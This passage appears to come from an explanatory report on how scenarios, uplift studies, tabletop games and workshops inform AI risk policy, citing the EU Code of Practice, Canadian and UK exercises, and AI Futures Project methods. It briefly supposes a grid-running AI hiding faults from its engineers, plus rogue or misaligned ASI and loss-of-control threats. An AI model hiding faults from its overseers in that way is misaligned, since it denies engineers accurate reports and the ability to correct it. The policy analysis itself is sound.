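One suitable test is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI. Suppose a company recruits 40 people with skills like the gang's and gives them a copy of a control system that isn't connected to a real grid. Half of them can use the model without its safeguards. If 12 of those 20 take over the system, compared with 2 of the 20 without the model, the company has good reason to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. If only 2 succeed in each group, this threat looks less serious, although the model might still help a more skilled gang.

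*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) made an early case for using scenarios in risk assessment. It reviews ten techniques that industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power use to assess risks, and suggests how companies trying to build AGI could apply them to catastrophic risks. One is scenario analysis, in which people imagine how the future could develop and look for risks. Another is the fishbone method, in which people start from a harm and repeatedly ask how it might occur. For the grid attack, scenario analysis might start with a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the fishbone method with a country that has lost electricity.

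Koessler and Schuett recommended both techniques, but recommended three others more strongly: classifications of risk, structured collection of experts' forecasts, and tables that rank risks by likelihood and severity. They warned that none of this would be enough unless companies also tested their models for dangerous capabilities. They also wanted companies to set up procedures to make sure the results affect decisions.

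### What the EU's Code requires

Two years later, European regulators made scenarios part of the process. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary and offers companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules on large-scale risks, which appear online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed these rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

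Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed must:

1. List the large-scale risks that the model could create. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Write scenarios for each risk.
3. Use the scenarios to model the risk, test the AI, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
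4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If it isn't, the company can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

The grid attack would fall under cyberattacks. The Code only requires the scenarios to be "appropriate" and sets no minimum number or length, so companies have a lot of discretion.

Their choices can still affect how hard they have to test. The Code always requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities. When a scenario involves misuse, the testers must also be at least as good at this as the attackers in the scenario. Matching a small gang probably adds little to the work, but matching a foreign intelligence agency could take more skill and computing power.

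Each company must also write a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. For each of the four required risks, the company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one level that its model hasn't reached, and outline the safeguards for each level. The framework doesn't have to include the scenarios. When the company releases a model, it must give the EU's AI Office a report with the results of its risk modelling, but the scenarios themselves are not on the list of required contents.

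Companies can gather information from lay people as well as experts, so they could use scenario-based envisioning, in which members of the public write about how a technology might affect them.

The Code is good evidence that regulators take scenario writing seriously, but it can't show that a scenario has ever changed a release. A company report linking a safeguard to a failed test, and that test to a scenario, would be stronger evidence.

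### Playing the scenario as a game

In a tabletop exercise, the players can change the course of events at every step. If a game began with the grid attack, the team playing the American government might wrongly blame China and cut off its supply of computer chips. The Chinese team might then retaliate, and the players would soon face a crisis that the scenario's writer had not considered.

In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. All of them want to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that the game began in 2018 as free-form role play. In late summer 2019, the designers turned it into a structured game at a five-day workshop in Oxford. They developed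 it further at a second workshop in February 2020 and began testing an online version that April.

People can try anything in free-form play, but sessions are hard to compare. Fixed rules make comparison easier, but the designers' assumptions about AI then influence every game.

The facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An expert in drawing out other people's judgements then questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen. They described 12 recurring patterns, including these:

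- Teams commonly stole one another's AI models or technical secrets.
- Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally.
- Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time.
- The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
- Rivals usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising companies.

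These findings are the facilitators' observations, and the study had no control group. Three people's recollections of 43 games are also much weaker evidence than 43 independent results, because someone who expects theft may be more likely to notice and remember it. Some patterns follow from the design; for example, players race partly because the game is about a race. The gap between what companies told governments and what they did is more interesting, since the players seem to have chosen it themselves. The role-playing also had limits, as even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

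The clearest documented change is in the facilitators' opinions. They became much more worried that a race could lead to war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. But AI advanced rapidly during those four years, so the games may not have caused these changes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues planned to report separately on how the game affected players.

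Other organisers say that games change how people think. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI can replace every job by 2030. Participants arrived with ideas for programmes such as unemployment insurance and retraining, and left questioning what human participation in the economy is for. This is the organisers' account, and the change in participants' thinking may not have changed any policy.

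### Planning for national security

On 26 March 2025, about 30 intelligence and security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss what AI could mean for national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results.

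The organisers chose the scenarios beforehand. They combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which gave 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. They selected five:

| Scenario for 2030 | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has barely improved, but many more people use it | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
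| Precarious Precipice | AI does many kinds of work, and AGI may be one breakthrough away | People gradually lose influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more actors each control an ASI | War |
| Hyperpower | One actor controls the only ASI | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control ASI | Human extinction |

The grid attack could happen in either of the first two futures. The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They also included two in which people control ASI because some companies and policymakers are hoping for this, although the organisers thought it highly unlikely.

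Participants discussed the scenarios but didn't write them. They received a background paper in advance and worked in groups, two of which had facilitators from the government's foresight agency. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted the published scenarios from that paper and drew the report's main messages from the discussions and earlier research. An appendix summarises what each group said, without naming anyone. Participants could comment on a draft. The published scenarios compare AI in 2030 with AI in 2026, so the text must have changed after the workshop.

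The appendix is therefore the best guide to what participants thought. It covers separate discussions of a single ASI under American control and one under Chinese control. In the first, participants debated benefits as well as dangers, and their greatest fear was nuclear war, perhaps started by a rival that struck before the American lead became too great. In the second, they identified no benefits. The technology was the same, so the difference probably came from what people assumed about the two countries. An exercise like this can reveal such assumptions, which someone then has to question.

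The report mainly recommends that governments start preparing for the possibility of AGI or ASI within five years. This recommendation doesn't show that participants thought ASI was likely, because the organisers had put ASI in three of the five scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota support the recommendation with an argument that doesn't depend on what happened in Ottawa. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance would justify preparing for something with such large consequences.

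They also divide possible policies into "no regrets" actions, which should help in several scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter most in one. Protecting digital systems from cyberattacks is a "no regrets" action that would help against the grid attack, while an emergency "kill switch" for ASI is a "necessary bet". They suggest that governments may need to start on both kinds immediately.

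The report doesn't identify a government decision that the exercise changed, but the exercise has entered the policy debate. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (August 2026) cites it when arguing that these risks deserve officials' attention. Policy Horizons Canada, the foresight agency, also published four scenarios for policymakers in *Foresight on AI* (February 2026), but the timing alone doesn't show that the workshop influenced them.

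The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. For the original set, officials gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They reduced these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Other groups could vote by the same criteria to keep unusual scenarios in their sets.

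The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference those policies make. In one of the new scenarios, for example, many of AI's harms are hard to contain with security measures. Officials could add the grid attack to it, suppose that the law requires grid operators to keep spare transformers, and ask how much sooner the power would return.

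According to the foreword, people across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies. Neither the foreword nor the introduction gives an example of a policy that changed as a result. Outsiders can't check the claim without such examples, though officials may have good reasons to keep them private.

### Planning for lost jobs

In July 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with civil society, held a two-day workshop in Washington with the Windfall Trust. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations considered two versions of 2030. In the "Slow" future, disruption is gradual, and people may work fewer hours than they would like. In the "Fast" future, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Participants had to find actions that would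 be worth starting in 2026 in either case.

The organisers developed the scenarios partly from work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They explained beforehand, in Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, that scenarios would let people discuss something concrete instead of debating probabilities in the abstract.

They also supplied a list of possible recommendations. Small groups, some focused on the United States and others on the rest of the world, revised and added to the list. Participants then voted for the proposals they found most promising. The fixation experiments suggest that people who begin with a list may stay close to it, so the votes are better evidence of which proposals participants liked than of what they would have suggested on their own. The organisers summarised the results without attributing views to anyone. They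 planned a fuller scenarios report for autumn 2026, led by the Windfall Trust, and a separate report on recommendations.

The two futures helped show which policies depend on the speed of change. American participants generally wanted more training in both. Participants in the global discussions more often thought training mattered mainly in the slow future, and preferred public investment and social protection in the fast one.

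Many participants also worried that their proposals were too small for the fast future. The task may have contributed, because people looking for policies that suit both futures will tend to leave out drastic measures that make sense only in the worse one. A group could avoid the problem by keeping a second list for emergencies, like the Canadian "necessary bets".

Partnership on AI presents the votes as a snapshot of support and doesn't report that any institution has acted on them. It does say that in 2024 the US Department of Labor used Partnership on AI's earlier guidelines on sharing prosperity. This claim comes from the organiser and concerns different work, so it is weak evidence of what the scenarios achieved.

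### Testing a policy with a story

In the methods described so far, people start with a future and work out what to do about it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, proposes starting with a policy. A supporter of the policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the policy probably has a serious weakness.

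The team's main example comes from writing its own scenario about what the US government should do. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. But it realised that neither country would have much reason to trust the agreement unless it could check that the other was complying, and much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. The team therefore added a crash programme earlier in the scenario to develop that technology, and named the programme after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

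The team says this changed its policy priorities as well as its story. In this case, at least, it describes a specific change of plan and the scenario step that caused it. But the team also invented the method, and the priorities were its own, not a government's.

Liability law is another example of how much the result depends on the choice of story. In *AI 2027*, the leading company must choose between continuing to use an AI that may be misaligned and risking its lead over China. The team argues that making developers liable for harm would help little at that point. The same law might work much better against the grid attack, because a company that could have to pay for months without power would have a strong reason to stop criminals from using its model, and courts could still enforce the law. The team accepts that liability may make sense for someone who worries mainly about misuse.

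A policy that passes the scenario test may still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps a client reject unrealistic plans but doesn't guarantee a good building. One reader objected that leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim. If so, a story in which every country calmly follows its interests could make a policy look safer than it is.

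### Do vivid scenarios narrow planning?

Planners who have studied the grid attack in detail may prepare for little else. They might pay for better defences against hackers, which would do nothing to prevent the grid cover-up, in which the AI that runs the grid hides faults from its engineers. Kahn's warning about the possibilities that scenarios leave out applies here. The AI Futures Project describes anchoring on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of writing it.

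Official use can make the problem worse. The Government Office for Science wants every British department to use its five scenarios as a shared baseline. This makes plans more consistent, but if all five have the same gap, every department's plans may have it too. Under the EU's Code, a company doesn't need outside testers if its new model is as safe as an earlier one. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different risk scenario. It must also show that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences. Failing to imagine a different risk scenario therefore isn't enough by itself to avoid outside testing, but it could contribute to a dangerous model getting less scrutiny.

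The usual advice is to plan for several futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that AI is too hard to predict for anyone to rely on a single forecast, and recommends judging each strategy across several plausible scenarios. The AI Futures Project recommends something similar. This approach helps only if the scenarios differ in ways that matter to the plan. For example, five scenarios about hackers from five different countries would still leave out the possibility of a cover-up.

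Planners can also prepare for a harm without knowing its cause. Backup power would help hospitals after either the attack or the cover-up. One participant in Ottawa compared this kind of preparation to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. But an action can look free of regrets only because the chosen scenarios leave out those in which it would be regretted. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's "no regrets" list includes encouraging widespread use of reliable AI. Elsewhere they warn that people could gradually lose power by relying on AI too much, even if each system does what its users want. In that future, a government might regret having encouraged AI use.

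The most convincing reply is to keep looking for what the scenarios missed. The Code requires companies to include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and to monitor their models after release. Serious incidents and near misses then feed into the next list of risks. Governments can also review their scenarios regularly, as British officials did after three years. Between reviews, governments could ask each department to report events that don't fit any scenario.
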